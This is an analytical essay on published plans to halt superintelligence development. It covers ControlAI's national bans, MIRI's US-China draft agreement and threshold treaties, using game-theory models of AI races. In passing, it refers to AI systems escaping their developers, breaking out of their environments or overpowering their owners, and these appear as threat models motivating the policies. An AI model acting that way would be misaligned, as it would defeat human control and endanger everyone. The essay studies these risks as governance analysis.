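# How plans to halt superintelligence expect national measures to bring other states into a treaty

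## What are superintelligence halt plans, and why do they need other states?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is much more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. A halt plan is a published proposal to stop developing ASI worldwide until people can do so safely. Supporters of a halt fear that humans would lose control of ASI. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) observes that most critics of the prohibition attack its feasibility because, they say,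 a state that stops alone falls behind one that continues.

Halt plans are meant to answer that objection. Several start with measures that one government can take alone and end with a treaty that nearly all states have joined. Five examples show the range of these plans.

- *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, proposes national prohibitions that countries could adopt at once, then international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing them.
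- ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* (2025) is the campaign for those prohibitions. Citizens in any country brief lawmakers and officials and ask them to take a position.
- The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, supply the text and the reasoning.
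- The middle-powers agreement (2025) starts without either superpower. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete with the United States or China in frontier AI. The treaty's duties would bind them only after membership passes an activation threshold, here a share of world GDP and population.
- Plan A comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is closer to a slowdown than a halt, but it needs rivals to hold back in the same way.

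### What a halt would stop, and what it would leave alone

ControlAI's list of national measures starts with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, then covers precursors, which are things that help build superintelligence but aren't superintelligence themselves. ControlAI uses the word for capabilities, such as automated AI research and hacking, but elsewhere it can mean resources, such as chips. Laws like these are first-phase measures, which a plan asks individual states to adopt before a broad treaty exists.

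Scher and colleagues also want a training compute limit, a legal cap of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) on training any one model. By their figures, two models openly released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four or five times that much. This halt would therefore forbid training that companies already do, on models well short of superintelligence.

People could keep using the AI they already have. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would also allow what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that do not combine all three of autonomy, generality and high capability. One of his examples is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow. Plan A would allow even more. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, argues that GDP could double every year during the "slowdown".

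Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In *Critique of The Narrow Path*, the blogger starship006 (2024) similarly objects that ControlAI's conditions, which include a ban on AIs improving AIs, are costly and that the steps needed to meet them would probably be unpopular.

### Why one country cannot do it alone

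Scher and colleagues argue that if only the cautious stop, everyone else will carry on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would eventually catch up too.

The danger also crosses borders. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a shared harm, since a system that escapes its developer threatens the developer's rivals just as much. A state with a perfect ban at home still faces the risk from projects elsewhere, and it gives up its own share of the benefits.

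A company barred from training a model in one country can also try another, and its researchers and investors can follow. Data centres are harder to move than people or money, which limits relocation, but companies have many countries to choose from. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) in 37 countries. They warn that with so many independent actors, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all.

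Critics start from similar facts and conclude that nobody should stop first. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The institute argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt the premise because they see little in China's public statements or conduct that looks like a race to superintelligence, but they add that talk of a race could still provoke one.

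A treaty has a related weakness, because it binds only its parties, the states that have joined. Article I of MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* forbids each party to develop superintelligence and requires it to prevent such development at home. Most non-parties hardly matter, since a state without large data centres cannot build superintelligence today. Holdouts are the non-parties whose absence could defeat the treaty, because they could build superintelligence or shelter those who do. More states may become holdouts if, as Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

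### From one law to a treaty

The route from a national law to a near-universal treaty has five links.

1. One state adopts first-phase measures.
2. A second state's government recalculates: it comes to think the risk greater, a halt more practicable, or racing less rewarding.
3. The second state accedes. Accession is the formal act of joining a treaty.
4. Other states accede, drawn in by a founding coalition, the states that began the agreement.
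5. The parties press the holdouts until they join or cannot build.

ControlAI describes most of this process in half a sentence: nations act at home first, "then building enough consensus and pressure for an international treaty". Scher and colleagues rely on the later steps, expecting a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, and governments to sign once they understand the risks better. A plan with many steps can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If five independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, all five will succeed only about one time in three.

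Four mechanisms could move a government along the chain. Example means that one state's action leads another to copy it, as when a foreign ban convinces legislators that the danger is real. Demonstration means that a working national rule gives evidence that a halt is enforceable and affordable. Trade terms favour parties to the treaty over non-parties, so that a government gains markets, chips or AI services by joining. Coercion aims to stop or punish a state that keeps developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement mentions sanctions, asset restrictions and, where other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. A chip embargo is a trade term if any state can end it by joining the treaty, and coercion if its purpose is to leave a particular state unable to build superintelligence.

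National measures can influence other governments through example and demonstration, which change what those governments believe, or through trade terms and coercion, which change what they gain or lose by joining a treaty. Whether changing beliefs alone could be enough to bring them in depends on how each state's outcome is affected by what the others do.

### Two games with the same players

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, presents a model that can produce either of the two games at issue. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a prize A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with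 probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, each state expects a payoff of 6 when both hold back and 6 − c when both race. If only one races, it expects 8 − c and its rival expects 4 − c. The tables list the first state's payoff first.

With a low cost of danger (c = 1), the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

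| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **First state races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 points instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. The payoffs have to change, through either a penalty on racing or an equal reward for restraint. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the penalty or reward exceeds 1 point. Above 2 points, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does.

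With a higher cost of danger (c = 4), the same model gives a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and must each decide whether to trust the other or settle for a rabbit:

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **First state races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now a state that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, for a payoff of 6 rather than 4. It races only if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and reassurance can be enough to move the two states from racing to restraint. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 2/c, which is 50 per cent when c is 4 and 20 per cent when c is 10. The game changes type at c = 2, because below that value racing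 is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The model fits halt plans only loosely, because its baseline option is slower, safer development and one of the two countries always gets AGI in the end. It also describes countries that could race to build AGI. A middle power that could never win the race instead has to weigh the benefits of joining a treaty against the drawbacks.

Repetition is the standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma, since each side can punish cheating in later rounds. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once and ends the game. The threat of retaliation works best while both governments think that AGI is far off and that steady development benefits them more in the meantime than mutual racing.

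### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The title refers to calls for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman leave open how likely loss of control is. They start from two assumptions made by advocates of racing and examine what else follows from them.

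The first assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals would otherwise keep pace or intervene, and the superintelligence must be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. The second is that states know about this advantage, act rationally and put their own survival first.

Three dangers follow. First, a nuclear-armed rival that understands the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. The project is too big to hide, and spies who get in can steal the model and erase the lead. Second, a sudden leap leaves little time to work out control methods, and a system that can overpower every foreign army can also overpower its owner's. Third, even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over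 their own country's institutions, which in the American case means the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

If all this holds, each state prefers mutual restraint and would race only because it thinks the other will. An agreement can then work even if verification, the checking that states are complying, is imperfect. Enforcement hardly matters, since the prospect of war may be enough to deter cheating. Katzke and Futerman think verification would be feasible because a superintelligence project needs enormous data centres that outsiders can spot, and because it differs from ordinary civilian AI, so inspectors would not need to see much else. They acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could undermine this.

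Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States is 90 per cent sure that it can control a superintelligence, sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, and counts Chinese dominance as just as bad as extinction. Building then carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and waiting a 20 per cent risk, so it builds. It would wait only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. The example leaves out war and domestic upheaval, which favour waiting, but under its assumptions verification would have to be a good deal stricter than "far from perfect".

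A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler condition for the switch between the games. Racing against a state that has paused stops being attractive once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the switch comes at 10 per cent. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, but that does affect how much trust each side needs, which is why an objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, matters. He thinks any arms-control equilibrium would be extremely unstable, because breaking out is easy and a state that fell months behind might never catch up.

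Roussel and colleagues find that the trust dilemma arises only in some cases. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on how bad each state thinks catastrophe would be and how far one is ahead of the other. If both think it bad enough, both pause on their own. If they are equally advanced and fear each other more than the technology, both race. In other cases the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. This last outcome is difficult for a halt plan because the laggard already believes the leader will hold back, so more proof of the leader's restraint would not change its decision.

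The assumption that states are well informed looks the weakest. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers, lacking concrete evidence, are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes in the prize but discounts the danger is in the situation shown in the first table, where a neighbour's ban is an opportunity. An example or demonstration would work on such a government only if it first raised its estimate of c.

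## How does ControlAI expect national bans to lead to a treaty?

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, first proposed a treaty and only later added national laws as a step before it. Between 2023 and 2026, he and his colleagues also changed the plan's starting point from any two states to any country with willing lawmakers, and then to the United States. The later versions rely heavily on the claim that a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence on its own.

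### A treaty that any two states could start

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the full text of a treaty with two thresholds for training compute. Each party must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including military systems. Developers of systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. A separate clause bans AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use. The parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve.

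In this version the treaty comes first and national laws carry it out. It enters into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it. If neither had large data centres, almost nothing would change. If the United States ratified without China, it would have to give up its best models while China kept its own. This would be a heavy sacrifice, because the treaty's ban on possession and use would outlaw even running open models above the cap, such as DeepSeek-R1.

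The treaty text gives a third state little reason to join. It contains no penalties for non-parties, and it commits members to distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, including to countries that never signed. A state could therefore stay out, keep training large models and still expect a share of the benefits. Enforcement is also weak. The parties promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. Until then, they declare their own hardware and report suspected projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

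A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposes the compute cap alongside mandatory safety evaluations and a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would put advanced AI under democratic oversight. The treaty's agency would also do research on powerful AI for humanity as a whole. A year later, ControlAI made a shared laboratory of this kind its main reward for states that join the treaty.

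### Phase 0 already contains a treaty

*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes measures for countries to adopt immediately (Phase 0), then international institutions (Phase 1), then scientific work to build powerful AI that people can control (Phase 2). ControlAI expects Phase 0, if governments carry it out well, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

starship006's critique lists four safety conditions in Phase 0. No AI may improve other AIs, and none may be capable of breaking out of its environment. None may be "unbounded", meaning that its developers cannot say in advance what it will and won't be able to do. The last condition limits general intelligence so that no system reaches a superhuman level. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said that a licensing regime would enforce this limit mainly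 through compute thresholds. To account for better algorithms, regulators would also test AI systems against human remote workers. A system that did better than the humans would count as having crossed the threshold, however little compute it had used.

Miotti tried to limit the burden of the first condition by applying it only to "found systems", which developers grow through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them line by line. This exempts ordinary software but still covers chatbots. He most wanted to prevent GPT-4 from giving considerable help in developing GPT-5, and he acknowledged that companies were already using their models to speed up their engineers.

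Phase 0 includes an international treaty alongside these domestic rules, so it is less national than the phrase "adopt immediately" suggests. Preventing anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence for 20 years requires the participation of every country that could build it in that time. Phase 0 therefore depends on much of the participation that national bans are expected to bring about.

The package would also be hard for some countries to copy in full, because it gives enforcement to national regulators who are independent of politicians and can stop training runs or revoke licences. A one-party state such as China could adopt the prohibitions but would struggle to offer such a regulator, so foreign governments would have to rely more on inspection.

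### What Phase 1 offers members

Phase 1 is mostly meant to keep participating states from dropping out. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti worried that a country that had limited its own AI would see others rush ahead and question why it should keep its limits. He proposes to prevent this with a combination of monitoring, punishment and reward.

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would track stocks of computing power and check that each country ran a proper licensing regime. The plan would also cap the computing power of each data centre. A government that cheated would then have to smuggle in more chips and wait years to finish a much larger training run, which would give other countries time to respond. Miotti described a group of countries that would set up the system together, then monitor and sanction countries that did not follow it.

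The reward for joining is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint laboratory comparable to the European physics centre CERN. It would be secured like a national defence project and allowed to do more advanced research than private companies. Signatory countries would receive its results once GUARD had shown them to be safe. This fixes a flaw in the 2023 treaty, which gave states that stayed out the same benefits as states that joined.

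Gus Docker, the podcast's host, raised the example of Nigeria, whose government might expect its economy to grow faster outside the system and doubt that the benefits would ever arrive, since so much powerful research can also do harm. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem. He said GUARD would release only what it had shown to be safe, and would pass some results only to the governments of participating countries. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the reward hard to value, because Nigeria would be accepting limits now in exchange for whatever a future laboratory decides it can share.

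Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for an international research monopoly with the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans, the 1946 American proposals to put atomic energy under an international authority. They think the AI proposals face some of the same obstacles. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and the superpowers built their arsenals separately. Rendall and colleagues also ask whether states would accept as much monitoring as a halt needs. Most governments would consider this question before taking any interest in GUARD, because members must accept inspection.

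When Docker asked how the United States and China would reach agreement, Miotti pointed to the IAEA, the convention against biological weapons and the widespread bans on human cloning. He also argued that the alternative to cooperation is war between nuclear powers, so governments should try cooperation first. That argument might persuade both superpowers, but it applies whether or not another country has already passed a ban, so it doesn't explain what the first ban would contribute.

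### The reviewer's objection

In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held a hackathon in which participants looked for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* contains a summary of one entry, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six policies and concluded, among other things, that states would need more incentives to sign the treaty. An unnamed reviewer singled out the same weakness in Phase 0. The point is a good one, although a one-sentence comment on a hackathon project carries no authority of its own.

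The incentives come in Phase 1, but a government that accepts Phase 0 has to restrict its companies immediately. In return, it gets the prospect of GUARD, a laboratory that nobody has built. Unless the US or China joined and contributed researchers and chips, GUARD could offer very little, so the earliest members would take the largest risk for the least certain reward. ControlAI could reduce this problem by writing GUARD's funding and access rules into the first treaty.

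Miotti also replies that safety is itself the incentive to join, since a state protects itself by joining if superintelligence threatens everyone. This argument is stronger for some states than for others. If the United States stopped, several of the projects most likely to produce superintelligence would end, whereas Nigeria would hardly reduce the danger to itself by joining, because the projects that threaten it are elsewhere. A government can therefore fully believe in the risk and still prefer to let other states do the stopping.

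### Briefing lawmakers, one country at a time

The Direct Institutional Plan (2025) turned the theory into a campaign aimed at lawmakers, civil servants and journalists. Besides the bans, ControlAI asks each country to license advanced AI development and to require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

ControlAI assumes that politicians have not acted because most have never heard the case. Its briefings give them both the warning and a policy to support. Public supporters then give ministers a reason to take the subject seriously, and ControlAI has drafted bills for the UK and the US that they could take up. In the terms of the race model, the briefings are meant to raise a government's estimate of the cost of danger without waiting for a foreign example.

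ControlAI explains the last stage in much less detail. Countries that have acted at home are supposed to build "consensus and pressure" for a treaty, and ControlAI adds that each country's commitment makes a global restriction more likely. It does not say what kind of pressure they would apply, or to whom. In *Designing the DIP*, which Longterm Wiki preserves, ControlAI says that a good plan must address the whole problem from end to end. It criticises AI evaluation groups such as METR for testing models, passing on the results and then hoping that some government or company will take some unspecified action. The same criticism applies to ControlAI's own plan, which does not specify how a British law would lead China to sign a treaty.

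ControlAI's plan can also be read more generously. Citizens can run the campaign in any country, so Britain and Germany could each pass a law because of separate campaigns using the same arguments. Governments that reached the same conclusion independently would find a treaty much easier to negotiate. This version relies less on countries following each other's example, but it needs a successful campaign in every country that matters. The campaigns work through open lobbying, a free press and elected representatives. China offers campaigners little of that, so ControlAI would have to reach the Chinese government through other governments.

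The briefings have had some effect on lawmakers. In the British pilot, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties publicly backed the campaign in under three months. ControlAI said this was more than one in three of those it had briefed, which implies about sixty briefings. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that by August 2026 the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany, and had over 125 supporters among British lawmakers and over 30 among Canadian ones. It had also briefed the UK Prime Minister's office.

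These figures cover only the start of the process. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than their colleagues, so the one-in-three rate may not hold for the rest. Even if all 125 British supporters sat at Westminster, they would be fewer than a tenth of the two houses. They also may not all support a ban, because the pilot counted parliamentarians who recognised extinction risk and favoured binding regulation of the most powerful systems. That is a much weaker commitment than voting to prohibit superintelligence, let alone to join a treaty that limits chips.

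### Ban superintelligence alone, limit precursors together

In April 2026 two of Miotti's colleagues, Leahy and Alfour, distinguished what a country should do alone from what it should do only with others. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes proposals to ban new data centres in the United States, but supports countries banning superintelligence unilaterally.

Leahy and Alfour first object that a data-centre ban would not stop superintelligence. AI companies could spend the money on better algorithms instead and run them in existing data centres. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs $73. Companies could also build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba would continue developing AI despite the ban.

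The second objection is that a country that restricts computing power and current AI systems on its own becomes weaker, because both have military, scientific and commercial uses. It would be taking a "leap of faith" that others would reciprocate, and Leahy and Alfour see no reason to expect China to do so. They prefer international agreements whose limits take effect only once a critical mass of states has joined. The middle-powers agreement works the same way.

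This appears to contradict the Direct Institutional Plan, which asks individual states to prohibit precursors immediately. Part of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "precursors". The 2025 plan uses it to mean capabilities, while Leahy and Alfour use it to mean all the tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building superintelligence. They go on to discuss two of these, computing power and the AI systems now in circulation. The 2025 plan does not list a ban on data centres.

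| Measure | ControlAI, 2025 | Leahy and Alfour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Each state, now | Each state, now |
| Ban on automated AI research | Each state, now | Not discussed by name; fits their definition of a precursor |
| Ban on hacking capability | Each state, now | Not discussed as a ban; they count such capability among strategic precursors |
| Licences for advanced AI | Each state, now | Not discussed; they warn against restricting AI development alone |
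| Limits on data centres | Not on the list | Only once enough states have joined |

The overlap is clearest in hacking, though. To illustrate how valuable precursors are, Leahy and Alfour mention Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that they describe as superhuman at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A state following the 2025 plan would prohibit that capability without waiting for other states. A state following the 2026 argument would see the same prohibition as harming its security unless its rivals accepted it too. Automated AI research raises a similar problem, and a state would lose more by giving it up now than in 2024. Leahy and Alfour note that AI systems now carry out a majority of software development tasks, and software is a large part of what AI researchers produce.

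The two positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different countries. ControlAI tried out the 2025 plan in Britain, where a ban on automated AI research would sacrifice less military and economic power than it would in America. Leahy and Alfour are writing about the United States. One could argue that countries behind the frontier should restrict capabilities now, while the leader bans only superintelligence and leaves all other restrictions to a treaty. However, ControlAI has not made this argument, and it says it wants to take the same approach to Washington.

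### What a threshold changes

A threshold is the best answer so far to the hackathon reviewer because it removes much of the risk of joining early. The RAND game shows this even in its prisoner's dilemma form, where both countries race and each get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back.

Now suppose a treaty binds only when both countries have joined. A country that joins gets 6 if the other also joins and 5 if it doesn't, because then the treaty has no force and both keep racing. A country that stays out gets 5 either way. Joining never leaves a country worse off than staying out, so it can join without trusting the other to do the same.

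Even once the treaty binds, a country that cheats without being caught gets a payoff of 7, so the members still need inspection and penalties. With many countries, states will also be tempted to stay out if the treaty can take effect without all of them. If 60 states are enough to activate it, the sixty-first can race alone while the others hold back. So the critical mass has to include every state that could build superintelligence, or the members need a way to make staying out unattractive.

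Leahy and Alfour choose the second course. They suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size. Countries that automate too much of their economy, or that put general-purpose AI into military command, could face sanctions, tariffs or embargoes. They say that countries have a legitimate right of self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence. The penalties would therefore also apply to choices that many governments would regard as ordinary economic or defence policy, and a government would have to weigh that before helping to create the system.

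In the same game, the one measure that ControlAI still wants countries to take alone, a ban, helps if the other government already fears superintelligence enough. Suppose that the first country stops unconditionally. With a low cost of danger, its rival gets 6 for stopping and 7 for racing, so the early ban loses the leverage that a conditional promise would have kept. With a high cost of danger (c = 4), the rival gets 6 for stopping and 4 for racing, so the ban gives it the reassurance it needed to stop. If the rival doesn't fear superintelligence enough, the ban is safe only if the first country really does give up nothing by stopping.

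### The American version

By June 2026, Miotti was calling for the United States to act first. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and work with other countries on a "trust but verify" agreement. Members would stop developing superintelligence in their own territory. If a country outside the agreement tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

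A British ban could influence other states mainly by example, but an American ban backed by a policy of prevention would also affect what they can buy. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, and that most of the leading designs come from Nvidia in the United States. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

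The leverage may not last. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The plan therefore needs to work quickly, but it begins with changing legislators' minds, which could take time. He concedes that most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously and that the US government has very little interest in international cooperation. But he also points to the breadth of the coalition. The people who called for a prohibition in 2025 included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

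Miotti also takes encouragement from nuclear weapons, because people once doubted that non-proliferation could work and no country has detonated one in conflict since 1945. But nine countries have acquired them. Non-proliferation can still count as a success if nobody uses those weapons, whereas a halt would fail with the first uncontrollable superintelligence. The record on acquisition is therefore the better comparison, and it is less encouraging.

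### Does banning superintelligence cost a state nothing?

Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower every government's security forces and threaten human extinction. This is hard to dispute if nobody will be able to control the technology, as Miotti assumes. But a government racing to build it expects to control it, and so sees a ban as giving up an enormous prize.

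The appeal of racing against a state that has paused depends on the risk of catastrophe. At the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues use, the simple formula W/(W + D), where W is the value of victory and D the harm from catastrophe, implies that racing stops being worthwhile once catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent would have to consider catastrophe 49 times as bad before it had reason to stop. Human extinction may well exceed both thresholds, but a government that expects a more recoverable catastrophe, or thinks its engineers will solve the problem in time, may not see the harm as reaching either.

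Roussel and colleagues do find that the leader loses nothing by pausing when both states fear catastrophe enough to pause on their own, because it then has no rival to stay ahead of. Otherwise, their model assumes that safety reduces capability, so a state that pauses gives up part of its chance of winning. They judge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads. On their account, pausing "costs nothing" only if ControlAI's briefings have already convinced both Beijing and Washington of the danger.

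A narrower defence of the claim is that a ban on superintelligence alone leaves a country its chips, data centres and current models, so it forbids almost nothing that anyone is doing until somebody is close to building superintelligence. But companies that openly aim at superintelligence might move their research to another country. Leahy and Alfour raise this risk as an objection to a data-centre ban, and it applies to their own proposal too. The country would also give up more as the technology approached superintelligence, because its government would have to stop projects that had become very valuable.

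Identifying the point at which AI becomes superintelligent is even harder. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said that researchers have no science of intelligence that would let them locate it, and that developers keep discovering new abilities in a model long after training it. A regulator with only a ban on superintelligence therefore cannot tell which training run will break the law. To be safe, the government has to stop companies some way short of that point by limiting compute, automated research or general capability. These limits are Phase 0's other conditions, and they do have drawbacks.

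A ban on superintelligence that doesn't limit chips or research has little effect on foreign governments for the same reason. If American companies kept building data centres and automating their research, a Chinese official would have little evidence that the United States had slowed down. Congress could repeal the law, and the companies would still have the capacity to build superintelligence. Limits on chips or research would be better evidence because they are harder to reverse and easier to see, but if the United States imposed them first, it would be taking the leap of faith that Leahy and Alfour advise against.

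## How do MIRI's proposals get from today's laws to a US-China agreement?

MIRI's draft agreement avoids the leap of faith that Leahy and Alfour warn against, because it requires neither the United States nor China to stop first. Until they sign, each country mostly prepares by locating its AI chips, learning to test new models and setting up a communication channel with the other government. Limits on training then bind both countries at the same time. A country that moves early risks little, but its early measures do little to persuade other countries, so something other than national law has to bring the two governments to negotiate.

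### An agreement with two founders

Scher and colleagues put the agreement under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system from day to day. Parties must enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training and report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. A run between those thresholds needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the data centre, so an American company would need the Chinese inspector's approval even to train a model with a fiftieth of the permitted compute.

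Verification relies mostly on monitoring hardware. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party has to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) in facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university laboratories but very few individuals. The United States and China also continue their own intelligence work, and the technical body has to share everything it learns with them.

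A party that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, which gives the suspected state 24 hours to open the site. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so as drafted either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Each would have to rely on spying to detect violations by the other, which are the ones it fears most.

Any state can join, though later members get little say. Amendments take effect once the council agrees to them. MIRI drafted an earlier treaty to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and that treaty looked much more like the United Nations. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members, and most decisions needed only a majority. Scher and colleagues chose a smaller council because it can change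 the rules faster and because no AI agreement would work without both leading powers, but they leave room for other states to join the council later.

The idea that the two powers must go first has support outside MIRI. Singer (2026), who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the United States and China will have to lay the foundation for a global conversation about AI. This argument is about diplomacy in general and doesn't depend on either country considering a halt.

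### What governments could do now

Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could begin today, many of them meant for Washington.

- To prepare for an agreement, governments would map data centres and chip-smuggling routes, and develop chips that can reveal where they are and what kind of work they are doing. They would keep advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries and avoid building secret data centres. The joint measures include a hotline between American and Chinese officials, shared standards for testing whether openly released models could help make biological weapons, and an exchange of data-centre locations among countries with sizeable AI industries.
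- To build expertise, they would train people to monitor AI, pay for trial verification projects that use satellite images and other public data, tighten security at AI companies and teach the public more about what AI development could lead to.
- At home, the United States would have AI companies share non-public information about important advances with officials. A government team would assess models and plan for particular milestones before anyone reached them. A White House body would coordinate strategy, and an agency would study the implications for weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

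None of these measures limits what a company may train. ControlAI's first national step is a prohibition, whereas these measures would give a government the ability to impose one later. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls that ability an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for restricting dangerous AI internationally. MIRI expects it to lead eventually to a coordinated halt.

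These measures are attractive because a government could want most of them without fearing superintelligence. Any security agency would like to know who is smuggling chips and whether a new model can help build a weapon. For the same reason, a foreign government could learn very little from them about whether the country adopting them wants to stop the race. A country determined to win would also assess its rivals' models, protect its laboratories from spies and count everyone's chips. China would have particular reason to be suspicious, since American export controls already restrict its access to AI chips and better tracking could make those controls stricter.

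Even this preparation is incomplete. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, decisions about releasing models, or diplomacy with China on reducing AI risks. A June 2026 executive order began to set up classified evaluations focused on hacking, but they are voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead. Responsibility is similarly unclear among China's ministries.

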